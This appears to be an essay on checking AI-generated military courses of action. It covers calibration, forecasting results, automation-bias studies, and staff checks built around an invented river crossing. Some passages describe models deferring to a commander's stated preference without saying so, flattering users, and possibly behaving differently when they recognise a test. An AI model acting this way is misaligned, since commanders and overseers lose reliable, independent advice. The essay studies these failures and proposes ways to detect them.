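*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model's stated confidence is just more generated text. In training, the model learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. The paper cites evidence that models are often overconfident and that their self-assessments get worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. War is likely to present many such problems. People can correct the figures, for example by treating the model's 70 per cent as 60, but only if they have enough past results on similar questions.

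Training can also help. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that rewards justified confidence and penalises confident mistakes. After this training, the model gave low confidence to most of the answers it still got wrong.

Football is a useful test because matches are frequent and have clear results. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), models gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and separately rated their overall confidence. The probabilities broadly matched what happened, with no consistent bias. The result a model rated most likely was correct for 49.8 per cent of forecasts in the lowest-confidence group and 73.1 per cent in the highest-confidence group.

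The probability and the confidence rating resemble what ODNI calls likelihood and confidence. The test suggests that a staff could use the probability in its statement of likelihood if the tool has a record on similar questions. The staff could use the confidence rating to decide which judgments to check first, though the rating isn't a probability of being right.

### Forecasting the enemy

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. The choice of system still matters, because a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals. Four of the ten professionals also beat every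 individual bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result for several systems. (Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records.) Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses human forecasts from 2024, which the institute also lists as a limitation. The objection doesn't apply to Wilson's result, which compares people and bots in the same season.

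*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) makes a criticism that is more important for a planning staff. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters receive the current market price. By August 2026, none of the forecasters had reliably beaten that price. A tool that estimates the chance of a northern attack has no market price to start from.

The leading forecasting systems also do more than answer one prompt. The top system on ForecastBench breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. A planning tool that adds "70 per cent likely" to a paragraph may have done none of this, so its maker can't cite those systems' results as evidence for the figure.

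Many likelihoods in a briefing are also conditional, such as the chance of an ambush if the convoy takes the slow route. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions. The institute is working on a new test.

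Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a commander who is choosing between COAs. Suppose past convoys with heavy escorts were ambushed more often because commanders sent heavy escorts down the most dangerous roads. A tool could correctly predict that heavily escorted convoys are more likely to be ambushed, and a commander might conclude that he should send a lighter escort. He needs to know how adding vehicles to the escort would change the risk on the road he plans to use.

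Alexander describes an attempt to measure whether AI can answer causal questions like this. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on to see what difference it makes.

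## Do explanations help officers catch a bad recommendation?

A planning tool could give a completely faithful account of why it recommended a COA, and the commander might still not notice that the COA is bad. The account helps him only if reading it makes him more likely to reject bad COAs and accept good ones. Researchers have often tested this with members of the public, but there is very little evidence from soldiers.

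### Relying more and relying better

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking it needs. It can lead knowledgeable people into obvious errors, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). An officer may follow bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). In the second case, for example, nobody looks for mines on the slow route because the tool's plan didn't mention any.

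People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Both tendencies matter in war. Patriot air defence missiles killed three friendly airmen in 2003, and Hawley (2017), a psychologist who led the Army's later work on Patriot crews' vigilance, blames "a complex mix of human and machine failures". In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

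Appropriate reliance usually means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which is different from relying on it more. Suppose a tool recommends ten COAs, of which seven are good, and an officer accepts five of the good ones and two of the bad ones. He has made six correct decisions, counting the bad COA he rejected. If explanations then persuade him to accept all ten, he makes seven correct decisions but no longer catches any bad COAs.

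Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, think reliance on a tool should be judged by whether the user had good reason to expect it to do better than he would, not by the result. A commander who follows sound advice hasn't relied on the tool inappropriately just because he meets an unlucky ambush. The grounds for reliance can change from case to case, just as a photographer trusts a camera's automatic exposure except in snow.

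### Explanations that persuade

Several early studies found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would raise their scores. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time.

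Bansal and colleagues used an AI that was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote short arguments supporting the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Workers who read these arguments were in a similar position to a staff officer reading a model's rationale, which may also support a bad recommendation.

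The AI's help raised accuracy on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly improve it further. On the beer reviews, people were right 89 per cent of the time with the AI's confidence alone and 88 per cent with an explanation as well. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes for themselves.

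### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If a program reports only that there is a way out, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the program draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation reflects how the program found its answer, "largely irrelevant" to a single decision. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn a system's abilities over time.

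Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In all five tasks where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but showing people only the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation, achieved the same result. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, presumably knowing the results, so the split may be less clear than it looks.

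An explanation can let an officer check some parts of a COA. If a tool writes that the slow route takes nine hours because it is 270 kilometres long and the trucks average 30 kilometres an hour, an officer can check the distance on the map and do the division. The claim that the slow route is the best option is harder to check. Fok and Weld describe a similar problem, in which someone has to decide which of a maze's three exits is closest. They conjecture that drawing the path to the recommended exit wouldn't help much, but drawing the shortest path to each exit would.

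Even then, the reader would have to trust that each path was the shortest to its exit, so a tool could still pair the path it recommends with a weak alternative.

### Chains of thought and fluent reasons

Newer experiments use language models, whose explanations read more like a staff officer's. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a model's answers. Explanations again increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

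Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the chain of thought directly. They showed high school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems with DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw a different kind of explanation.

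| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers about 54 per cent of the time with or without the chain of thought. That result doesn't support their conclusion that chains of thought make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. The one-sided argument fits the conclusion better, since it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

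People also rated the one-sided argument as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and the actual chain of thought as the least helpful. But a different model had written the argument after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so it wasn't a record of R1's reasoning. A commander's feeling that he understands how an AI tool reached its recommendation is therefore poor evidence that he does.

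Omissions are particularly hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one chain of thought about a moral judgement and say whether it contained an error. Readers reported an error in 69 per cent of chains with a planted contradiction, 66 per cent of those with an invented detail, and 39 per cent of those that left out an important step. They also reported an error in 16 per cent of error-free chains, so some of the correct reports were probably guesses. Readers who missed an error trusted the model about as much as readers of error-free chains did.

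Omissions were also the most common fault in the untampered model reasoning that Park and colleagues examined. This is a problem for a staff that has to spot what a one-sided rationale leaves out. Moral judgements about pictures are very different from convoy planning, though, and an officer who knows what a logistics plan should contain might notice a gap more easily.

### What is known about soldiers

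Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), the largest experiment on a military task, tested 9,000 civilian adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings. In most rounds, they then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" or was still in testing.

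People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was highest, at 25 per cent, for people with a moderate background and lowest, at 16 per cent, for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, these figures include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, which is good use of advice. The researchers also didn't assign people's backgrounds, so the result doesn't show how a short course on AI would affect a headquarters' officers.

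In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

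These are shares of all the trials analysed, with good and bad advice combined. After adjustment for differences such as practice scores, cadets followed wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent. Cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The public survey also took place in 2022, three years before the cadets' test, when people had much less experience of AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. This is sensible if the description is true, but a vendor's unsupported claim might have the same effect.

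Neither aircraft experiment gave participants reasons for the advice, so the results don't show how a fluent rationale would affect them. Kahn and colleagues say there is limited evidence on how militaries interact with AI, and they want similar tests with sergeants, mid-career officers and senior officers. A headquarters would most need an experiment in which serving officers judge COAs, some of them flawed, with a model's rationale attached, but none of the experiments described here did this.

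Advice on training has somewhat better support. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 people work with an AI in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Some read documentation about the AI first, some trained with it and some did neither. The most useful information included how the AI made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than the person. Those who had trained with the AI were more willing to take risks but reported a weaker understanding of how it worked. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with practice.

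Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, wants military schools to add mandatory reflection phases to planning exercises to counter automation bias. CSET says such organisational measures can work but that mishaps remain possible, especially when people are under stress.

### In the briefing room

A briefing adds pressures that these experiments lacked. An officer with 20 minutes left has time to read a rationale but not to recalculate the plan, so he can only trust the rationale or ignore it. Rank also makes it harder to object, and the participants didn't have to tell a colonel, in front of his commander, that his recommendation was wrong.

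Officers may also find the tool more credible if the colonel presents its argument. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, members of the public followed human analysts more often than AI when the advisers were described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues found almost no such difference among cadets, so it is hard to say how officers would react to a model's argument presented by a colonel.

Park and colleagues changed only the tone of some explanations, for example by replacing "might" with "definitely". Readers reported errors in 50 per cent of the cautious versions and 41 per cent of the confident ones. Slides have little room for words like "might", so an officer who shortens a model's paragraph to fit on one could make its errors harder to spot, even if the facts stay the same.

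The order of the briefing may matter too. Fok and Weld note that people who see an explanation before forming their own view can become anchored to it. The US Army's 2014 briefing format put the recommendation before the facts. This saves the commander time, but he hears all the evidence already knowing which recommendation it is meant to support.

A commander who has made his own estimate is better able to catch a bad recommendation. Participants in the aircraft experiments had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, and most kept it, so they rejected a lot of good advice too. A commander's own estimate will therefore protect him best if he also knows what evidence would make him abandon it.

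Questions from other staff sections help because each section can verify a different part of the plan. The logistics officer can check the fuel and the engineer can check the bridge, as the section chiefs did when they caught the drafting errors at Fort Polk. If each of three officers independently had a 40 per cent chance of noticing an omission, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. If all three read only the same slide, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance could be much closer to 40 per cent.

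A red team, a group whose job is to attack the plan, also makes it easier to object to a senior officer's proposal, but it needs time and access to the planning file. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that a person who only approves a machine's actions gradually loses attention and skill. Better tools may make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

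### Using AI to question the plan

In their article for the Modern War Institute, the three captains from Fort Polk call their executive officer's AI-generated questions the most underappreciated use of the tools. The executive officer took the questions into the meeting where the staff sections fit their parts of the plan together. One question was about the brigade's biggest vulnerability while one unit passed through another's positions. The captains say using the questions "enhanced rigor without displacing judgment", but they don't report how many flaws the questions exposed or whether the staff would have found them anyway.

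There is a good argument for having AI ask the staff questions. A question gives them nothing to accept, which reduces the risk of automation bias. Mistakes also do less harm, since a pointless question wastes a minute and a bad COA can lead to the loss of vehicles and lives. The faithfulness of the model's explanations matters much less too, because the staff can check the fuel without knowing why the model asked about it.

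The nearest experimental support comes from Palod and colleagues' study, where the group that saw arguments for and against an answer accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group that saw only the answer. However, the difference on wrong answers was only about seven judgements out of nearly 100 in each group, which could easily be chance. The group that saw the full chain of thought was just as accurate overall. Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations covering the two most likely answers, which didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

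A model may also fail to ask about what is missing. When Park and colleagues asked models to find errors in the same kinds of reasoning, omissions were the hardest for them too. The wording of the request made a big difference:

| Request to the model | Omissions found | Sound reasoning wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| List of error types to look for | 79% | 20% |
| Look specifically for omissions | 90% | 50% |

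If 20 of 100 rationales left out something important, the first request would flag about 16 of them, along with 16 of the 80 sound ones. The second would flag 18 of the 20, but also 40 of the sound ones. Fewer than a third of its warnings would be correct, and a tired staff might start to ignore them.

The questioner also needs information that the planner lacked. If the ammunition report never reached the planning file, the far unit's own supply sergeant could tell the staff that the figure in the plan was out of date. A second model using the same file could generate a question about how much ammunition the unit has, but it couldn't detect that the figure was outdated.

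## What would a staff have to check before briefing an AI-generated recommendation?

Nearly all the checks are already part of planning doctrine, so a staff can carry them out without knowing how the model works. The following example, including all its figures, is invented to show how the checks fit together.

At 0800 a brigade with 400 vehicles receives an order to cross a river that night. It can set off at 2000 and must have every vehicle across by dawn, at 0530. The northern crossing site is 40 kilometres away, where the river is narrow. The southern site is 10 kilometres away, but the river is wider there and enemy guns can reach it. A language model reads the planning file, drafts a course of action for each site and recommends the northern one because the brigade would lose fewer vehicles.

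### Fix the criteria before the model runs

The commander says what matters before anyone opens the tool. He chooses two criteria, losses and time, and decides that finishing an hour earlier is worth three vehicles. An officer saves that decision with the date and time. Each COA then has a cost, and the lower cost wins:

cost = vehicles lost + 3 × hours

In Marine Corps University's training slide *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, the commander also specifies his criteria before the wargame. He names six, including tempo, logistics and political considerations. A staff that waited to weight them until the scores came in could make almost any COA win. Schropfer showed that even an honest staff can reverse its recommendation with a wrong weight. A language model adds to the danger because an officer who asks it to defend the northern site will probably get criteria that favour that site.

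The staff should also think through the problem before using the model. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), a civilian planner at the Pentagon, wants officers to settle the who, what, when, where and why themselves and only then use AI to go deeper. Otherwise, he warns, a staff may be unable to explain its conclusion beyond "copying and pasting model text". He is writing about Pentagon offices, but a brigade's plans officer could easily have the same problem.

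### Trace the facts, then look for missing ones

An officer numbers every factual claim in the two COAs and writes its source beside it, citing the specific paragraph of the order or the individual report. He deletes any claim he can't source. He traces the draft's claim that "Enemy artillery covers only the southern site" to a drone sighting at 0600 that the intelligence section had marked as "unconfirmed," a word the model had left out.

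AI models often seem to treat unconfirmed reports as fact. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models the documents for ten fictional crises and asked for a mission analysis of each. Planning experts had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, some of which described errors to avoid, including this one. In the part of the analysis on known facts, the models made the listed errors 44 per cent of the time.

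Omissions were a bigger problem. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the requirements right. Of the required items that briefs didn't adequately cover, about 60 per cent were missing entirely and fewer than 2 per cent were wrong or unsupported. These figures come from a keyword search that left 28 per cent of the failures unclassified. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments in a table. The model cited the table three times but wrote only "willing regional partners". An officer checking that phrase against its source would find the table and mark the claim as supported.

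Each section chief should list what the plan must cover in their field before reading the AI-generated draft. The engineer's list for the river crossing includes the state of the northern approach road, which is missing from the draft.

The benchmark has limits. A 3,000-word cap kept some relevant content out of the briefs, a language model graded them, and no human staff wrote briefs for comparison. Three of the four researchers work for Scale AI, which is also helping to build Thunderforge. But their results give a staff little reason to expect that letting a model reason for longer will solve the problem. When the researchers tried this with five of the models, scores moved by at most 0.08 on a scale where a perfect brief gets 1, and in no consistent direction.

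### Mark the assumptions that would reverse the choice

The staff finds three assumptions behind the recommendation:

- The enemy's guns stay where the drone saw them. If they move north, the brigade could lose 16 vehicles at the northern site instead of six, and the southern site becomes the better choice.
- The northern approach road will bear the bridging trucks. If it won't, the northern COA isn't feasible.
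- Enemy aircraft stay on the ground. If they fly, the brigade loses about five more vehicles at either site, so the choice stays the same.

The first two need attention before the briefing. Engineers can settle the second by inspecting the road that morning. NATO similarly uses an early reconnaissance team to help confirm key assumptions and fill gaps in the staff's information.

The staff cannot remove the assumption about the guns, because the enemy could move them at any time, so it arranges another drone flight at 1900 and asks the commander to make a final choice of site before the brigade leaves at 2000. Models are poor at spotting such needs. In the benchmark, they met only 31 per cent of the requirements on the critical information a commander still needs, compared with 72 per cent of those on constraints and restraints, which the documents mostly stated. NATO lets the staff propose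 this critical information, but only the commander can approve it, so he should see the list in any case.

### Recompute the timings and supplies

An officer now works out the timings in a spreadsheet, with speeds and crossing rates from the brigade's own records:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the site at 20 km/h | 2 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Build the bridge | 3 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Cross 400 vehicles at 100 an hour | 4 hours | 4 hours |
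| Total | 9 hours | 8 hours |

The model had estimated 8 hours for the north and 7¾ for the south because it used the daytime speed of 40 kilometres an hour. This understated the time for both sites, but more for the northern one, which is four times as far away. The brigade would finish there at 0500 rather than 0400, half an hour before dawn. AI tools at Fort Polk got timings wrong by 30 to 60 minutes, which is at least as long as that half-hour margin.

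With six vehicles lost in the north and 14 in the south, the totals are 6 + 3 × 9 = 33 and 14 + 3 × 8 = 38, so the northern site is still the better choice. The staff can also watch the estimate of northern losses, since the two sites would tie if it rose to 11 vehicles.

The same officer checks the fuel and finds that the draft made no provision for the longer drive to the northern site. Each of the 400 vehicles has to travel 30 kilometres further. At an average of two litres a kilometre, that takes an extra 400 × 30 × 2 = 24,000 litres, or three loads for a 10,000-litre tanker.

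Asking the model to check its own arithmetic would be a weaker test, because it could use the wrong speed again. *IFPV* (2026) uses a similar separation in software, where one module generates plans and another tests them in simulation against an opponent. Mission success was 19.4 per cent higher than with a language model that planned in a single step, but that comparison doesn't show whether the plans would be better than a staff's. Simulations and spreadsheets also can't make up for poor inputs, and the estimates of six and 14 vehicles are still somebody's judgement about the enemy.

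### Let other people wargame it

The officers who used the tool to produce the course of action shouldn't play the friendly side alone in the wargame, since they may want to defend their work. Someone from another section can play the brigade, and the intelligence officer plays the enemy. NATO warns that wargaming without a well-prepared staff will fail or give biased results, so the players need time to read the course of action first.

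The model can help by suggesting enemy moves. Canter thinks an AI tool that acts as devil's advocate would be more useful than one that does the analysis, partly because models tend to flatter their users and hierarchies already have too many "yes men".

In this game, a tank breaks down on the only road to the northern site and blocks it for 45 minutes. The last vehicles cross at 0545, in daylight. This gives the staff a reason to station recovery vehicles along the road and the logistics officer a reason to object to the northern COA, but one run of a game isn't enough to rule it out.

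### Name the officers and record the dissent

Three captains from Fort Polk say in a Modern War Institute article that a brigade is worse off adopting AI without named validators, version control and a single source of truth than not adopting it at all. That is their judgement after one exercise, but naming validators takes almost no effort.

For the river crossing, the engineer vouches for the road and the bridging times, the intelligence officer for the enemy's position, the logistics officer for the fuel, and the plans officer for the comparison. By putting their name to a product, each officer confirms that they have checked it, whether a person or an AI drafted it. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano describe human judgement at this level of automation as "active, visible, and attributable". An officer's name on a slide makes the judgement attributable, but the judgement is active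 only if the officer has checked the product.

Canter also proposes dedicated quality-assurance staff for AI, and calls a future in which agencies say "the computer did it" a nightmare. These specialists could test the tool, but the engineer should still be the one to vouch for the road, because the engineer knows how wet ground holds up under a loaded bridging truck.

The logistics officer prefers the southern site because one breakdown could leave the brigade crossing in daylight. The staff should record his reason in his own words, because a model that tidied the text might turn it into "some concern about traffic".

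None of these officers can confirm why the model recommended the northern site, so the staff needs a different kind of check for that.

### Run the question again

A planning file might contain a note from the previous evening that the commander favours the northern site, which the model's rationale doesn't mention. As in the hint test, an officer can run the model on the file with and without the note to see whether it changes the recommendation.

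One run of each prompt wouldn't be enough. In *Can large language models assist choice modelling?* (2025), the quality of a model's results varied between five runs of the same prompt, even with the settings fixed. So the officer runs each prompt 20 times, always in a new conversation with the same model version. He also tries a third prompt, which keeps the note but changes the drone report so the guns cover the northern site.

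| Planning file | Chose north | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 18 of 20 | 70–97% |
| Note removed | 9 of 20 | 26–66% |
| Note kept, guns moved north | 3 of 20 | 5–36% |

The interval shows how often the model might choose the northern site over unlimited runs. If the note made no difference, there would be a less than 1 per cent chance of a gap as large as 18 against nine, so the note almost certainly affected the recommendation. Twenty runs are too few to measure the effect precisely, and it could be anywhere from about 16 to 66 percentage points.

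Without the note, the model doesn't consistently recommend one site. About half of the 18 recommendations for the northern site probably depended on the note, though the officer can't tell which. None of the 18 rationales mentioned it, so reading them more carefully wouldn't have helped.

The third row tests a reason that the model did give. Barez and colleagues argue that a stated reason is irrelevant if reversing it leaves the answer unchanged. Here the answer changed, so the guns did affect it. The model's rationale was true but left out another cause.

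The test does not show which site is better, or that the model concealed anything on purpose. A model could choose the right site because of a flattering note, and the staff's own calculation still favours the north. The note may also contain useful information. If the commander favours the northern site because he walked the bank last week and found it firm, the file should include that reason so that the engineer can check it.

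The staff can't always keep the commander's preferences out of the file, though that would be simpler. NATO expects the commander to describe in broad terms the COAs he wants the staff to develop, and they can't plan properly without this guidance.

The officer also had to suspect the note. If the file contained 32 opinions and earlier drafts, he could remove all of them and see whether the answer changed. If it did, he could restore half at a time and narrow the cause to a single item after five rounds of 20 runs each, or 100 runs in total. This would fail if two items had an effect only in combination. He could also miss a small effect, because a drop from 90 to 75 per cent would usually look like chance with only 20 runs.

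The test should also look like ordinary work, because a model that recognises a test might ignore the note there and follow it in real work the next day. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) points to this risk.

### What the briefing should say

Suppose the engineers come back and report that the northern road is firm. The staff's rationale could then read:

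> We recommend the northern site. We expect to lose 6 vehicles there and 14 in the south, but the north would finish at 0500, an hour later than the south. You value an hour at three vehicles, so the north is better by the equivalent of five vehicles. This assumes the enemy's guns stay in the south, which is supported by one unconfirmed drone report. A drone will look again at 1900, and if we then expect to lose more than 11 vehicles in the north, we will recommend the southern site. Major Ortiz, logistics, dissents: "One breakdown on the northern road could leave us crossing in daylight." An AI tool drafted both courses of action. It chose the north in 18 of 20 runs with your stated preference in the file and in 9 of 20 without it, so we give its choice no weight. Major Ellis checked the road and bridging times, Captain Moss the enemy, Major Ortiz the fuel and Major Grant the comparison.

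The recommendation is the same as the model's, but it rests on figures that four named officers have checked. The staff doesn't claim to know why the model recommended the northern site. It avoids writing that "AI analysis confirms" the choice, because output that follows the commander's stated preference isn't independent evidence for it.

The model chose north in 18 out of 20 runs, which measures only how consistently it gave that answer. On a slide by itself, "the model chose north in 90 per cent of runs" could sound like a 90 per cent chance that the northern site is better.

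### Nobody tests officers this way

A plans officer who knew that the commander favoured the northern site might lean towards it too, and nobody would test him 20 times to find out. Because people have this bias, the Army told wargame players to set aside their sense of what the commander wants.

Staffs also fall short of their own doctrine. Guyer, Rovzar and Sprang (2021), in *Wargaming*, say that Army units often misunderstand the wargame or carry it out poorly for lack of time. A U.S. Army article describes the resulting ad hoc systems, which depend on a staff member happening to take an interest. When four qualified planners graded the same 190 items for Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' benchmark, they split two against two on 26 of them. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. No human staff wrote a brief for the benchmark, so it can't show that officers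 would omit less than the models did.

Most of the checks apply equally to a plan that people wrote, because a human staff also has to trace its facts, test its assumptions and record dissent. The checks are therefore not a double standard in principle, but a busy staff may check the AI's plan thoroughly and approve its own with little scrutiny. A commander who wanted to be fair would ask for a source list with both plans.

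The repeat test applies only to the model because a staff can run a model afresh 20 times in a few minutes, while an officer remembers his first answer and can't try again without the note. This is a better reason to run the test than to hold the model to a higher standard. A staff that rejected the model's preference for following the note, and then accepted the word of an officer who had read the same note, would gain very little. It would do better to give neither preference much weight and rely on the calculation.

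A model that defers to the commander could mislead every headquarters that uses it. An officer with the same habit misleads only one, though officers who attended the same schools may share habits too. The model's wider reach is a good reason for the Army to test it centrally, but a less persuasive reason to test each recommendation.

### The checks use up the time that AI saves

The brigade has 12 hours between the order and the start of the crossing. Under the one-third rule, its staff gets four of them, or 240 minutes. Invented but plausible times for the checks might be:

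| Check | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Criteria and weights | 10 |
| Facts and omissions | 50 |
| Assumptions | 20 |
| Timings and supplies | 30 |
| Wargame | 60 |
| Names and dissent | 10 |
| Repeat test | 40 |

Done one after another, the checks take 220 minutes, which leaves 20 for everything else. If different people trace the facts, recompute the timings and run the repeat test at the same time, the total falls to 150 minutes, which leaves 90 for drafting and briefing.

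Whether AI still saves time after the checks depends on how long the work took before. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say a planning team needs a week or more to write a mission analysis brief for one of their scenarios. Three hours of checks would take away little of that saving. A brigade that writes a whole order in 23 hours has much less to gain, and officers may take longer to check a plan they didn't write.

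The staff must also have enough people to work in parallel, and AI may lead headquarters to cut them. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) propose using AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while leaving largely intact the part that coordinates and answers for it. That would protect the officers whose names are on the briefing. However, the biggest cuts would fall on intelligence synthesis and running estimates, where people know whether the drone report was unconfirmed. Richards and Arrington also warn that a smaller staff is less able to cope with losing a section chief or its network.

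They propose that the Pentagon pick one headquarters as a testbed for AI-enabled staff designs. A pilot there could replace the invented minutes in the table with measured ones. It could also test the checks by planting errors in some COAs and counting how many are caught. That count would be more useful to other headquarters than another figure for speed.

If time is short, the staff should drop checks in an order the commander has approved beforehand. It might drop the wargame first, because it takes longest, and the checks on facts and timings last, because an error there could prevent the brigade from crossing. Canter has seen cases in which a late product was the worst outcome, and suggests that software could recognise when delay would do more harm than incomplete analysis. He would leave that judgement to programs with explicit, human-written rules, so that responsibility can be traced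 to a person. A staff that skips the repeat test cannot say what led the model to its recommendation, and should acknowledge this in the briefing.

### Approving a tool in advance

Suppose shells hit a bridge at 0200 with 300 of a brigade's vehicles still to cross. The brigade can raft them across at three sites, but every minute of waiting exposes them to more fire, so the staff has no time to trace facts or hold a wargame. AI tools can produce options in seconds, and some are already in service. Richards and Arrington describe the Pentagon's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, which does this for commanders and leaves the choice of targets to people. But an officer with ten seconds to decide can do little more than accept the top option.

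The Army already uses a lighter process for some decisions. Its 2026 handbook on division planning lets the staff refine plans during execution through the rapid decision-making and synchronization process instead of the full MDMP, as the U.S. Army sets out. A staff can go a step further and do the checking before the operation, on the tool instead of on each recommendation:

1. The staff defines a narrow class of problems, for example moving vehicles to one of a few raft sites that engineers surveyed within the past six hours.
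2. The commander sets the criteria and weights for that class.
3. The staff tests the tool on many such problems, including versions with planted remarks about what the commander wants.
4. The commander approves the tool for that class only, and names the officer responsible for it.
5. The approval lapses when the supplier changes the model or the enemy changes tactics.
6. The tool keeps a log, and an officer reviews a sample of its choices afterwards.

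The U.S. Army's *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)* provides a modest precedent. It tells staffs to test a new planning procedure by running the military decision-making process (MDMP) with it, ideally in an exercise, before giving it final approval.

The third step needs more trials than a brigade is likely to expect. If a tool makes no bad choices in *n* independent trials, the staff can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below roughly

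3 / *n*

Sixty trials without a failure could still mean a failure rate of up to 5 per cent. To bring that upper limit below 1 per cent, the staff would need about 300. It could run that many in simulation, but the result would then depend on how closely the simulation resembles the river, the rafts and the enemy.

For a problem this narrow, the staff may not need a language model. A short program could apply the commander's weights to the queues, distances and latest reports of shelling, and the formula would be the reason for its choice. The staff would not need the repeat test because the program would never read the note.

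The commander's weights are a weak point in either case. He may have decided at breakfast, when the brigade had a bridge, that saving an hour was worth losing three vehicles. At 0200, with the bridge gone and a battalion alone on the far bank, he might accept losing ten to save an hour, but the tool would still apply the old rate unless someone changed it.

It is harder to keep the tool within the class of problems it is approved for, because each problem has to be checked in the same few seconds. If a language model does the checking, the brigade depends on a judgement it may never have tested. Fixed rules are safer, such as blocking the tool when the engineers' survey is more than six hours old, but they cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. If refugees had gathered at one of the raft sites since the survey, the rules would still allow the tool to run, and it could send 300 vehicles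 towards them.
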